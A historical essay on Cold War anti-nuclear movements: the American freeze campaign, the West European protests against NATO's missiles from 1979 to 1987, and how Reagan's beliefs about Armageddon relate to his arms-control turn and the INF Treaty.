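Reagan said in 1982 that a freeze would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail." He believed the Soviet Union was ahead, and he had some basis for this. It had more land-based missiles than the United States, and its largest ones could carry more warheads. It had also deployed its new SS-20 missiles in Europe, while NATO was not due to deploy missiles in response until late 1983. A freeze in 1982 would have let the Soviet Union keep all its SS-20s and stopped the NATO deployment. It would also have given Soviet negotiators less reason to offer cuts.

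Supporters replied that the United States had more long-range warheads overall, mostly on submarines and bombers, and that neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. A freeze would also have stopped the next generation of Soviet missiles. Their argument is good on the overall balance but weaker on Europe, where there was a real imbalance in new missiles, though its military importance was doubtful.

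Verification was the other main objection. Satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers, and seismographs could detect all but small underground tests. Neither could show what a factory was making, and the Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory. Supporters pointed out that a complete ban is in some ways easier to police than a limit, since a single new missile of a forbidden type would prove cheating. That argument did not apply to warheads made and stored indoors. The critics were right that production would be hard to verify, but wrong that it would always be impossible. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, each superpower let the other station inspectors outside one of its missile plants.

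A third charge, that foreign agents had helped to instigate the campaign, was wrong. Reagan made it to reporters in November 1982, and one of his sources was *Reader's Digest*. An FBI report, partly released in March 1983, found that the Soviet Union did not control the movement.

### The decline after 1983

Polls in 1983 still showed about seven in ten Americans in favor of a freeze, but the movement was losing momentum. Reagan had begun to sound more like his critics. In April 1982 he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," and told protesters he was with them. In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that critics called "Star Wars." It offered frightened people a remedy that didn't depend on trusting the Soviet Union. As in 1950, the government could use the public's fear to build support for a weapons program, though this time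 the government promised protection rather than a bigger bomb.

The movement also had trouble deciding what to do next. Its national organization moved to Washington and put more effort into lobbying, which gave local volunteers less to do than the ballot campaigns had. Activists used *The Day After* in November 1983 to draw people to discussions, but press coverage fell rapidly after that year. In 1984 the Democrats adopted the freeze in their platform, and a new group, Freeze Voter, had 20,000 volunteers in 32 states, but Reagan won 49 states. The freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

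Boyer lists the thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev among the causes of the decline, but the movement was already shrinking when Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. The thaw can only explain why it did not recover. Meyer's explanation fits the dates better. He thinks that protest fades when the government appears able to manage the problem, whether or not it has solved it. This also fits 1963, when a treaty that left the weapons in place was enough to make most people stop protesting. Meyer doubts that the activists were simply tired, but fatigue could still have played a part, since exhausted volunteers had good reason to treat a reassuring speech as a chance to stop.

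### Comparing the three waves

All three movements grew among people who had been told of terrible dangers, so fear does not always paralyze people. It does not reliably lead them to support disarmament either, as the hydrogen bomb and the missile shield showed. Clear demands may have helped the test ban and freeze campaigns, since "stop testing" and "freeze" were easier to explain than an international authority that would own uranium mines. But those campaigns also had larger organizations behind them and came after the worst of the anticommunist mood had passed, and three cases are too few to separate these causes.

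They are not independent cases either, because SANE learned from the scientists and Forsberg designed the freeze to avoid the narrow appeal of earlier peace campaigns. The freeze may have attracted more people than the scientists did because its organizers had decades of experience to draw on.

None of the three histories explains why most sympathizers stayed home. Even if a million Americans protested in New York on June 12, 1982, they were only about one in 230 of the population.

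## The European movement against new missiles, 1979 to 1987

The movement in Western Europe was larger relative to population than the American freeze movement, and it faced a deadline. NATO planned to install new American missiles there from late 1983, so the protesters would know by that winter whether they had stopped them. Protesters in West Germany and Britain failed to stop the missiles. The original theory of learned helplessness held that people stop trying once they learn that their efforts change nothing. By that theory, these protesters should have become fatalists.

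### The SS-20 and NATO's answer

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometers. It could reach any city in Western Europe but not most of the United States. The superpowers' arms talks covered only intercontinental weapons, so no treaty limited the SS-20. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, complained about this gap in a speech in London in October 1977.

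Schmidt worried about what strategists called decoupling. If the Soviet Union threatened Hamburg with SS-20s and the United States could answer only with missiles based at home, the president would have to risk Chicago to defend Hamburg, and might decide not to. American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory would give him another choice. Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues point out in *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement* that some experts doubted this reasoning even then. Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons, and the British strategist Michael Quinlan did not believe that a nuclear war could stay confined to Europe.

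On December 12, 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 missiles starting in 1983 and, in the meantime, to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. West Germany would get all 108 Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles that could hit the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. The other 464 were cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that fly low to avoid radar, and would be based in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands.

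The protesters shared some of Schmidt's fears. According to *Do all paths lead to Moscow?* (Nehring and Ziemann, 2012), he feared that the United States would either abandon Western Europe or use it as a nuclear battlefield. He thought the missiles would tie the Americans to Europe's defense, while the protesters thought they would let the Americans confine a nuclear war to Europe. West Germans had already argued in 1977 about the neutron bomb, which was designed to kill tank crews with radiation and would probably have exploded on German soil. American officials then added to these fears, as when Alexander Haig told senators in January 1981 that "there are more important things than living in peace."

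Schmidt had the better argument about a war confined to Europe, because Soviet leaders were unlikely to have seen an American warhead landing near Minsk as part of a limited European war. The protesters had a stronger case about accidental war, because the Pershing II left Soviet leaders only minutes to judge whether a warning was real. The protesters also called the missile a first-strike weapon. It was accurate enough to threaten command bunkers, but 108 missiles were too few to disarm the Soviet Union.

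### Three countries

The movement began in the Netherlands in 1977, two years before NATO's decision, when the churches' peace council (IKV) launched a campaign to rid the world of nuclear weapons, starting with those on Dutch soil. Its poster showed a family of four pushing away a huge bomb. The message, according to Jim and Nancy Forest's *Hollanditis* (2019), was that ordinary people were less powerless against the arms race than they usually thought. IKV was thus encouraging people to believe they could influence policy, as well as warning them of a danger. Its first demand was also one that the Dutch government could meet without Soviet consent.

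The West German movement was a coalition of Protestant and Catholic groups, Greens, left-wing Social Democrats, trade unionists, women's groups, communists and veterans of the campaigns against nuclear power plants. They quarreled about violence, the state and the Soviet Union, and could agree only on rejecting the missiles. Almost 700 groups backed the rally in Bonn on October 10, 1981. In *Noah und Kassandra*, Warneke (2017) finds that the mainstream was nonviolent and wanted a Europe without nuclear weapons, but was willing to keep conventional armed forces.

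In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958, had shrunk to a few thousand members by the late 1970s but grew to about 100,000 by the mid-1980s. It wanted Britain to give up its own nuclear weapons as well as refuse the American ones. In April 1980, E. P. Thompson, who wrote *Protest and Survive*, helped launch a separate appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament (END), which called for a nuclear-free Europe "from Poland to Portugal."

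The best-known British protest began with 36 people, nearly all women, who walked from Cardiff to the air base at Greenham Common, where 96 cruise missiles were to be stationed. They arrived in September 1981 and asked for a televised debate with the government. When the government ignored them, they set up camp outside the fence. In December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around the nine-mile perimeter.

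| | West Germany | Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles planned | 108 Pershing II, 96 cruise | 48 cruise | 160 cruise |
| Main organizers | Churches, Greens, left-wing Social Democrats, local groups | IKV and other church groups | CND, women's groups |
| Against the missiles on any terms, 1981–82 | 39% | 52% | 36% |
| Main rally of 1981 | About 300,000 in Bonn | About 400,000 in Amsterdam | Up to 250,000 in London |
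| October 1983 | About 1 million in several cities | About 550,000 in The Hague | At least 200,000 in London |
| First missiles | November 1983 | None | November 1983 |

The poll figures come from the CIA's *The Peace Movement in Western Europe* (1982), an estimate prepared with other intelligence agencies. In each country, another 40 percent or so would accept the missiles if arms talks were under way or had failed.

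Public opinion alone does not explain the turnout. The British were almost as opposed to the missiles as the West Germans, but in October 1983 about one West German in 60 joined a rally, compared with perhaps one Briton in 280 at the London march. Several causes could account for this gap, since West Germany was more exposed than Britain and more of its churches, unions and parties took part in the debate. The rally in The Hague drew about one Dutch person in 26. Dutch parish networks had been working on the issue since before NATO's decision, and the Dutch government was still undecided.

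In the week before the Bonn rally of October 1983, the organizations made it easy to take part, even for people who would never have gone alone to a missile base. Time's *A peace movement peacefully masses against missiles* reported that hundreds of West German churches devoted their Sunday services to peace and that women in mourning clothes marched through half a dozen towns. Activists also put on concerts, films, pantomimes and debates.

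### The courage to be afraid

West German activists openly defended fear. The Protestant churches had chosen "Fear not" as the motto of their June 1981 congress in Hamburg, and peace activists there turned it into a call to be afraid, because nuclear death threatened everyone. In a televised discussion, a young man told Schmidt that he was afraid of his policy. One woman wrote to the Social Democrats that while her daughters laughed, or her small nephews played, she would suddenly think of them vaporizing, and she asked who could bear such fear.

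Much of the movement's theory came from the philosopher Günther Anders, whose older writings on the bomb found new readers in these years. Warneke explains that Anders thought people could now build things whose effects they could not imagine. In Anders's view, the senses register only what is near, a danger to everyone seems to threaten no one in particular, and people who have survived every disaster so far expect to survive the next one. He therefore told his readers to work at being afraid, have "courage to fear," and frighten their neighbors as well as themselves.

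The psychoanalyst Horst-Eberhard Richter compared the public to a gravely ill patient who would rather not hear the diagnosis, although only hearing it could get him to act. Richter contrasted fear of the whole arms race with the "halved" fear of people who dreaded only Soviet missiles and felt safer with every American one. Petra Kelly, a leader of the Greens, made a similar distinction in parliament in November 1983. She thought it right to fear the destruction of all life and wrong to fear the Soviet Union.

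Another psychoanalyst, Paul Parin, held that people deny a danger they feel powerless against and attach their fear to a lesser one that they can do something about. An opinion piece in *Der Spiegel*, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Comments on the Rapid Increase in Nuclear Fears* (1981), had argued similarly that tens of thousands of West Germans had fought the nuclear power plant at Brokdorf while ignoring the far greater danger of the new weapons.

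Parin's account resembles Witte's later idea that people may control their fear instead of the danger. But people may have protested at Brokdorf for a simpler reason. A power plant has a building site and a license that a court can revoke, so they had a chance of winning. The campaigns against nuclear power also later supplied the peace movement with people and organizations, according to Becker-Schaum and colleagues.

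Declaring one's fear was also a good tactic, because an expert could dispute a claim about missile ranges but could hardly tell a woman that she was not afraid. Nehring and Ziemann argue that activists stressed their fears to claim a say in decisions that officials treated as technical. Their declarations are therefore uncertain evidence of how much fear people felt. Schmidt, who liked to present himself as the voice of reason, eventually replied that he feared war too, and spoke of his service in Hitler's army.

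In *Apocalyptic Angst*, the historian Frank Biess treats fear as the movement's driving force and links the environmental protests of the time to a culture in which people expressed emotion more freely. Nehring and Ziemann find a wider mix of motives. Many trade unionists objected that the arms race wasted money poor countries needed, others wanted to end the division of Europe, and Christian groups rejected violence on principle.

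Supporters of the missiles accused the movement of exploiting fear. Helmut Kohl, the Christian Democrat who replaced Schmidt in October 1982, said his opponents were conjuring up fears of war, and his party answered the peace rallies with a campaign celebrating "10,000 days of peace." In June 1983 Heiner Geissler, the party's general secretary, told parliament that the pacifism of the 1930s had "made Auschwitz possible." Some protesters also drew on this history, comparing the planning of nuclear war to the planning of the Holocaust.

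Warneke's better objection is that the psychoanalysts presented a political opinion as a medical finding. The theologian Uta Ranke-Heinemann even wanted senior politicians examined for mental illness, and regarded support for deterrence as a symptom. Someone who feared the SS-20 more than the Pershing II might have been mistaken, but was not obviously sicker or less realistic than Richter. Supporters of the missiles were not all calm or numb, either. General Wolfgang Altenburg, a prominent advocate of NATO's decision, said in 1981 that he often felt so "sick and depressed" that he was a burden to his family, but he trusted deterrence. Frightened people took both sides, as they had over the American hydrogen bomb in 1950.

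### Soviet support

Some of the movement's opponents thought the Soviet Union was behind the protest. *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* (1982) attributes the shift in European opinion largely to Soviet propaganda. Documents that became available after the Cold War confirm that the Soviet Union tried hard to influence the movement. East Germany financed the West German Communist Party, and the historian Gerhard Wettig found in Soviet archives that Moscow gave "precise instructions" to the German Peace Union, a group close to that party. People from these circles helped prepare the Krefeld Appeal of November 1980, a petition that eventually collected several million signatures. It asked the West German government to withdraw its consent to the American missiles but made no demand about the SS-20s.

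Nehring and Ziemann accept Wettig's documents but not his conclusion that Moscow steered the movement. The Soviet Union and East Germany had tried to influence West German politics since 1949, so their efforts cannot explain why so many people marched in 1981. Only a minority of the groups behind that year's Bonn rally had ties to the Communist Party. In surveys, 2.7 percent of West German adults called themselves active in the peace movement, far more people than the party could direct. Another historian, Udo Baron, concludes that the communists could not force their policies on the movement.

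The CIA had reached a similar view in its May 1982 estimate. It called the movement's roots "indigenous" and judged that the movement would remain a political force without Soviet help, though this help partly explained its rapid growth. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Marine Corps dissented, attributing much of the movement's impetus to Soviet direction.

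Soviet influence probably affected the movement's demands more than its size. Communists could comfortably join a coalition whose only common demand was to stop NATO's missiles, since they never had to criticize the Soviet ones. Many of their partners knew this and worked with them anyway, partly because they wanted to overcome the hostility between the blocs.

The communist governments were much less tolerant of peace movements at home. Young East Germans in church groups wore a patch with the words "Swords into Ploughshares" and a picture of a statue that the Soviet Union had given to the United Nations. Police and teachers made them remove it, and some of the wearers lost their places at school. In Moscow in 1982, the authorities confined Sergei Batovrin, a founder of an independent peace group, in a psychiatric hospital. When Kelly and other Greens unfurled banners in East Berlin in May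 1983, the police confiscated the banners and sent the group back to the West.

That same month, three members of the women's group that had organized the walk to Greenham Common visited Moscow, where they met the official peace committee and sought out unofficial activists. END tried to build such contacts across Europe, although Nehring and Ziemann say that most of CND did not want them. According to Becker-Schaum and colleagues, the eastern activists insisted that peace was impossible without civil liberties, while their western visitors at first wanted to talk about disarmament.

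### After the vote

Before the protesters lost in parliament, parties that supported the missiles had won two national elections. Kohl won the West German election of March 1983, and in June British voters gave Margaret Thatcher a large majority over a Labour Party that had promised to refuse the cruise missiles. The West German journalist Josef Joffe thought voters cared more about the economy, and that visions of nuclear doom were not enough to decide an election. On this view, people could oppose the missiles without caring enough about the issue to change their vote.

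Cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common on November 14, 1983. On November 22 the West German parliament approved deployment by 286 votes to 226. The Social Democrats, now in opposition, had turned against it, and at a party congress days earlier only a handful had supported Schmidt.

Warneke writes that the West German public lost interest almost overnight. The movement could still draw large crowds until about mid-1984, when its turnout and organization collapsed, and most of the surviving groups turned to causes that looked more rewarding. Becker-Schaum and colleagues agree that the movement's national structure largely dissolved, but they write that it continued to mobilize large numbers of people after a brief pause. Each account is partly right, because the coalition was gone but well over 100,000 people still protested near the cruise missile base at Hasselbach in October 1986.

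The longest-lasting campaigns against the missiles had a particular place to defend or obstruct. Activists blockaded the Pershing base at Mutlangen, near Stuttgart, until 1987, although by then the public was arguing more about the activists' right to block a road than about the missiles. The women at Greenham Common stayed through repeated evictions, some of them until 2000, nine years after the last missile had left. Volunteers from the Cruisewatch network followed the missile convoys whenever they went out on exercises, to show that the military could not hide them in the countryside. These people had not become fatalists, but they were a small and unusually stubborn minority.

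The movement's collapse in 1984 is consistent with learned helplessness, but it is poor evidence of despair because protest can also fade after success. The American test-ban movement collapsed just as quickly after the treaty of 1963 gave it part of what it wanted. The freeze campaign also declined in 1984, without a defeat as clear as the West German one. Protesters may also have stopped because nobody could meet the demand for "no deployment" once the missiles were in place.

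Some of the movement's energy clearly went elsewhere. The Greens had entered parliament in March 1983 with 27 seats, and protest against nuclear power surged after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. This is evidence against a general sense of helplessness, though a person could believe that nuclear war was unstoppable and still campaign against a power plant. Only a survey that asked the same protesters before and after November 1983 whether citizens could influence nuclear policy could settle the matter, and none seems to exist.

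In the Netherlands, by contrast, the protesters did not lose in 1983. The Dutch government had supported NATO's decision in 1979 but put off deciding whether to accept its own missiles for two years, then postponed the decision again in December 1981. In June 1984 Prime Minister Ruud Lubbers announced that the Netherlands would accept the missiles only if the Soviet Union had more SS-20s in November 1985 than it had at the time of the announcement. *Cruise Missiles and the Western Party System* (1986) describes this as a way to deploy the missiles eventually while weakening the peace movement.

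Protest was only part of the reason for the delays. According to an account published by the Wilson Center, public aversion to the arms race contributed greatly to them, but Dutch party politics was more directly responsible. The two are hard to separate, since some members of the governing Christian Democrats opposed the missiles and the party drew its votes from the churches in which IKV was active.

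Lubbers's condition made the outcome depend on Moscow, but Dutch people kept trying to influence it. Before the deadline, 3.75 million of them, about a quarter of the population, signed a petition against the missiles, according to MDWiki. This suggests that people will keep taking part after years of delay if they think the decision is still open. It does not prove that the movement was as strong as in 1983, because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to The Hague.

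In late October 1985 NATO counted 441 SS-20s, more than the limit. Lubbers approved deployment and told parliament that further delay would damage the Netherlands' reliability as an ally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Approve Missile Deployment Plan*. The missiles were due in 1988, but the INF Treaty was signed before then and none arrived.

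## Reagan's belief in Armageddon and his turn toward abolishing nuclear weapons

Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, after years of telling people that the biblical end of the world might be near. Most people who believed the end was near had no power over nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell whether their beliefs or their lack of power kept them passive. But Reagan commanded one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. He kept a diary, and the government has since declassified many of his papers, so historians can compare his public statements with what he wrote at the time.

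### What Reagan said about the end of the world

In the Book of Revelation, Armageddon is the place where the kings of the earth gather for a last great battle. Dispensationalists, the most literal-minded of American evangelicals, read such passages as a forecast, while many Christian scholars read them as symbols or connect them with ancient events. Time's *Prophecies of the last days surface as a campaign issue* (1984) describes a common version of the forecast, in which the Soviet Union invades Israel and loses, another battle follows at Armageddon, and God begins a thousand-year kingdom. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth*, which matched the prophecies to current events, had 15 million copies in print by 1984.

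Reagan knew these ideas by 1971, when he was governor of California. James Mills, a state senator, later recalled Reagan telling him over dinner that everything was in place for Armageddon and the second coming of Christ. As president, Reagan wrote in his diary on May 15, 1981, after a meeting about Lebanon, "Sometimes I wonder if we are destined to witness Armageddon." On June 7, after learning that Israel had bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq, he wrote, "I swear I believe Armageddon is near." Peace Magazine's *Arming For Armageddon* reports that in October 1983 he told Thomas Dine, the head of a pro-Israel lobby, that he wondered "if we're the generation that is going to see that come about."

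Both diary entries were reactions to news from the Middle East, not to Soviet missiles, and in both Reagan dropped the subject at once. In the May entry, the next sentence was about a houseguest who had come to help his wife christen a Navy ship. Reagan seems to have thought of Armageddon when he heard bad news, and he may have meant it partly as a figure of speech. J. Douglas Holladay, a White House aide, said that Reagan used the word loosely, for the end of history in general.

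The journalists Ronnie Dugger and Joe Cuomo collected eleven such remarks. In Reagan's debate with Walter Mondale on October 21, 1984, Marvin Kalb of NBC asked Reagan whether he thought the country was heading for "some kind of nuclear Armageddon." According to the Miller Center's transcript, Reagan replied that he had only had philosophical discussions about the prophecies. He said some theologians thought the signs were coming together, but nobody knew whether Armageddon was "a thousand years away or day after tomorrow." He added that he had never said "we must plan according to Armageddon."

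Reagan's televised answer deserves less trust than his diary because he gave it as a candidate two weeks before an election, but the two are compatible. He took the prophecy seriously and did not claim to know its date.

### Was he a fatalist?

That fall, more than 100 religious figures signed a statement attacking the "ideology of nuclear Armageddon." The Christic Institute, the liberal group that organized it, worried more about the people around Reagan than about his theology. Its research director, Andrew Lang, said in Christianity Today's *Critics Fear that Reagan Is Swayed* that dispensationalism gave religious approval to the belief that conflict with the Soviet Union was "a historic inevitability," which might lead a president who shared it not to bother with arms talks.

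The journalist Grace Halsell went further in *Prophecy and Politics* (1986), in a chapter titled "Reagan: Arming for a Real Armageddon." She had joined two of the preacher Jerry Falwell's tours of the Holy Land. According to Publishers Weekly, the fundamentalists she interviewed there all believed that people had to fulfill the prophecy by fighting a third world war. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, also worried critics in 1982. Religion Online's *Time Is Running Out* quotes him as saying that he had read Revelation and believed the world would end, "by an act of God, I hope," and that every day he thought time was running out.

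The critics were right that such beliefs can discourage action. Lindsey wrote that the powers would surely use nuclear weapons in any future war, and that even an effective arms agreement would leave existing weapons in place. Petrova's study of beliefs about the end of the world suggests the same. But the critics had to infer Reagan's policy from his religion, and even dispensationalists disagreed about what their beliefs implied for policy. John Walvoord, the president of the seminary where Lindsey had studied, said that a believer had "just as much obligation to work for arms control as anyone else."

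Reagan's biographer Lou Cannon reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Halsell's. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from late 1983 to 1985, told Cannon that Reagan imagined Armageddon as a nuclear catastrophe and thought a leader could still prevent it or shield the country from it. Paul Lettow, who wrote *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), likewise thinks Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. A review quoted in No Left Turns' *Reagan's imagination and prudence* (2005) says Reagan wanted this "perhaps" because he thought the Bible foretold a nuclear war.

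Lettow had better evidence than the critics of the 1980s. *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Lettow, 2006) describes newly declassified directives, memos and summit transcripts, which make it hard to call Reagan a fatalist. In his memoirs, quoted by the Hoover Institution, Reagan complained that some of his own advisers "even claimed nuclear war was 'inevitable.'" He wrote this after leaving office, when he had a reputation to protect, but he had already spent years proposing ways to avoid such a war.

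It is much less clear that the prophecy caused these efforts. Reagan's dislike of the bomb goes back to 1945, long before his first recorded remarks about Armageddon. His belief in a divine purpose may have mattered more, by making him feel responsible instead of resigned. He wrote in his memoirs that after a gunman nearly killed him in March 1981, he felt he should use the years God had given him to reduce the threat of nuclear war. Being president helped, since few other people could reasonably have thought this task was theirs.

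### From dislike of the bomb to missile defense

Late in 1945 Reagan, then a liberal film actor, agreed to take part in an antinuclear rally in Hollywood, but his studio objected. Lettow argues that Reagan's early opposition to nuclear weapons lasted and "fueled his escalation" of American weapons production, according to Harvard Law School's (2005) summary of the book. In this account, Reagan wanted to use the arms race to strain the Soviet economy until Moscow was willing to negotiate. A missile defense would then make the weapons less useful, and the United States would share it so that everyone could safely disarm.

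Few people could have guessed this from his record. He had opposed SALT II, and in 1984 Mondale accused him of having resisted every president's arms control efforts. According to Anderson and Anderson, who both worked for him, he first publicly called for eliminating all nuclear weapons at a dinner in New York on March 23, 1982. The great rally there was less than three months later. He may have been answering the freeze campaign, but that doesn't mean he was insincere.

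Missile defense appealed to Reagan because he disliked relying on a threat to kill millions of people. In 1979 he had visited the command center that watched for incoming missiles and learned that it could not stop even one. The physicist Edward Teller made the case for defensive weapons to him in September 1982. McFarlane came to support missile defense a few weeks later because arms talks were stuck and the freeze movement was gaining ground in Congress, according to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*. The movement thus helped bring about a weapons program that most of its members hated.

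Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on March 23, 1983, a year to the day after his call for abolition. Richard Perle, his assistant secretary of defense, at first called the idea "the product of millions of American teenagers putting quarters into video machines." McFarlane privately called it "the Sting," a con in which the United States would trade a research project of doubtful value for deep cuts in Soviet missiles. But Reagan believed in it. According to an insider's account on the Margaret Thatcher Foundation website, he said that March that with a working defense he could offer to scrap every American missile if the Soviets scrapped theirs.

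A partial shield could also make war more likely. A shield that could stop 200 warheads would be useless against a Soviet first strike with thousands, but it might stop most of what the Soviet Union could fire back after an American first strike. Soviet leaders might therefore see the shield as preparation for an attack. Reagan responded by offering them the technology. Mondale called this "a total non-starter," and it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to it. But the offer makes sense only if Reagan was thinking about getting rid of the weapons on both sides.

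### The autumn of 1983

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed occurred later that month. From November 7 to 11, NATO staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83.

Many popular accounts say the exercise nearly started a war because Soviet leaders thought it was cover for a real attack. The military historian's website that published Craig (2023), *'The Day After'*, even describes the ailing Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, holding a trembling finger on the nuclear controls. The claim that war was close rests largely on the recollections of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain and remembered an urgent telegram about an American alert.

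In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles argues from Eastern European archives and interviews that Soviet leaders were never close to panic. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met four days after the exercise and discussed only domestic business. Soviet-bloc forces ended their alert on November 9, the day the simulated war turned nuclear, which they would have been unlikely to do if they expected a surprise attack. Nobody has found the telegram that Gordievsky remembered.

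There is also evidence of real Soviet alarm. In 1990 an advisory board to the president, drawing on more than 75 interviews, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger." The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that fought for the report's release, also cites an American general, Leonard Perroots, who wrote that a Soviet air army's measures during the alert had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons."

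Both accounts may be partly right, since commanders in East Germany and Poland could have been nervous about an exercise that the Politburo ignored. Miles has the better evidence about the top leaders, who would have had to approve a preemptive strike. But many Russian archives are still closed, and retired officials had reasons to deny misreading a drill.

Reagan's change of mind depended more on what he believed than on how close war really was. On November 18 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that he ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He did not mention Able Archer. But in 1988 McFarlane recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking their fear, and that the United States should ignore it in both cases. The diary is the better source because Reagan wrote it at the time.

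In the same entry he called a briefing on the nuclear war plan "a most sobering experience." He had also seen *The Day After* before its broadcast. On October 10 he wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed," but he concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war." By November he was calling the film antinuclear propaganda and planning to "take it over" by saying it showed why his policies had to continue.

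The first American missiles reached Europe that month, and the Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva talks on November 23. A film about nuclear war had depressed Reagan, but it did not paralyze him or change his mind about the missiles.

### A reversal or a change of tone?

In a speech on relations with the Soviet Union on January 16, 1984, Reagan imagined two ordinary couples, one Russian and one American, sheltering from the rain and finding they had much in common. He warned of dangerous misunderstandings and said he dreamed of the day when "nuclear weapons will be banished from the face of the Earth."

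In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer treats this speech as a turning point. She argues that that autumn's events, including the war scare, the film and the briefing, persuaded Reagan that a war could start by accident, so he began seeking better relations more than a year before Gorbachev took power. Craig gives the film much of the credit for a "stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy."

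Other historians think his aims had hardly changed. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* finds Reagan more complex than Fischer suggests, and notes that in the spring of 1983 he was already getting conflicting advice from hard-liners and from Secretary of State George Shultz. Miles points out that even the speech of March 8, 1983, in which Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire," included a call for the eventual "total elimination" of nuclear weapons. Reagan had asked for the war-plan briefing in October 1981, and the military had taken two years to prepare it, so it was not a response to the film.

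The diary supports a narrower version of Fischer's argument. Reagan wanted abolition before 1983, but that autumn he seems to have realized how much the Soviets feared him. He wanted to reassure them "without being in any way soft on them," and the January speech did roughly that. The speech also came when it did because the missiles had arrived, which let him negotiate from what he considered a strong position, and because he was running for reelection against people who called him a warmonger.

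### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

Reagan met Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985 and again in Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. There, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted the United States to confine SDI tests to the laboratory for ten years.

On the last afternoon, while he and Gorbachev argued about which weapons to include, Reagan said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it," according to the American notes. The talks failed because Reagan would not accept the word "laboratory." He saw SDI as insurance, since after abolition a country that had hidden a few missiles could threaten everyone else, while Gorbachev saw it as an arms race in space.

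The laboratory limit was a strange reason for the talks to fail, because SDI scientists still had years of laboratory work ahead of them. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, written by a veteran of the program, calls the importance both leaders gave the limit "an enigma." If Reagan had cared only about abolition, he could have accepted the limit, though the plan would still have needed the consent of the Senate and probably of the other nuclear powers. If SDI had been only McFarlane's "Sting," a bluff to win Soviet concessions, Reagan could have traded it for them then.

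In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to a separate deal on medium-range missiles, without limits on SDI. The resulting treaty banned the superpowers' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. The treaty covered only a few percent of the weapons in their arsenals, and both countries could keep the nuclear devices from the warheads. But it eliminated a whole class of missiles, while earlier treaties had mostly set ceilings.

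### Protest, pressure or Gorbachev

Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit for Reagan's turn. He points out that Reagan had opposed arms control for decades and began talking like a peacemaker when millions of people were marching. He also quotes Shultz's memoirs, which say Reagan told Shultz in October 1983 that if "arms control remains an issue," maybe he should go to see Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Two years earlier Reagan had proposed the "zero option," under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. European protesters had already been demanding zero missiles, and the proposal was partly meant to win over European opinion. Some in the Pentagon supported it because they expected Moscow to refuse.

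This is good evidence that protest affected what Reagan said and when he said it, but weaker evidence that protest gave him the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons, because he went furthest toward that goal at Reykjavik, when the American movement had shrunk and he could not run for president again.

Reagan's admirers credit military pressure for his success in arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) notes that critics expected his policies to wreck arms control, yet his administration became one of the most successful at it. McFarlane (2014) writes that Reagan met Gorbachev from the strongest position of any modern president. NATO's missiles in Europe did worry Moscow. Miles quotes the commander of Soviet missile defenses, who called them a "cocked pistol" at Moscow's temple. Gorbachev could get them removed only by giving up the SS-20s, and he would have had less reason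 to give those up if NATO had canceled its missiles in 1983, as the protesters wanted.

The problem with this explanation is that Gorbachev's predecessors had left the talks because of the same missiles. We can compare the changes in the Soviet position with their possible causes.

| Date | Protest in the West | American missiles in Europe | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1983 | Near its peak | First ones arrive | Andropov leaves the talks |
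| 1984 | Shrinking | Numbers growing | Chernenko's government stays away from talks on these missiles |
| October 1986 | Much smaller | More than half of the 572 in place | Gorbachev offers to clear Europe of them if Reagan limits SDI |
| February 1987 | Much smaller | Little change | Gorbachev drops the SDI condition |

The influence of his scientific advisers might explain why Gorbachev dropped his condition. Protest and the number of missiles cannot easily explain it, because neither changed much between October 1986 and February 1987. The physicists Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev had argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a missile shield far more cheaply than the United States could build one. In December 1986 Gorbachev let Andrei Sakharov, the dissident who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, return from internal exile. At a forum in Moscow in mid-February, Sakharov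 said SDI was no reason to hold up arms cuts. Gorbachev dropped the condition two weeks later.

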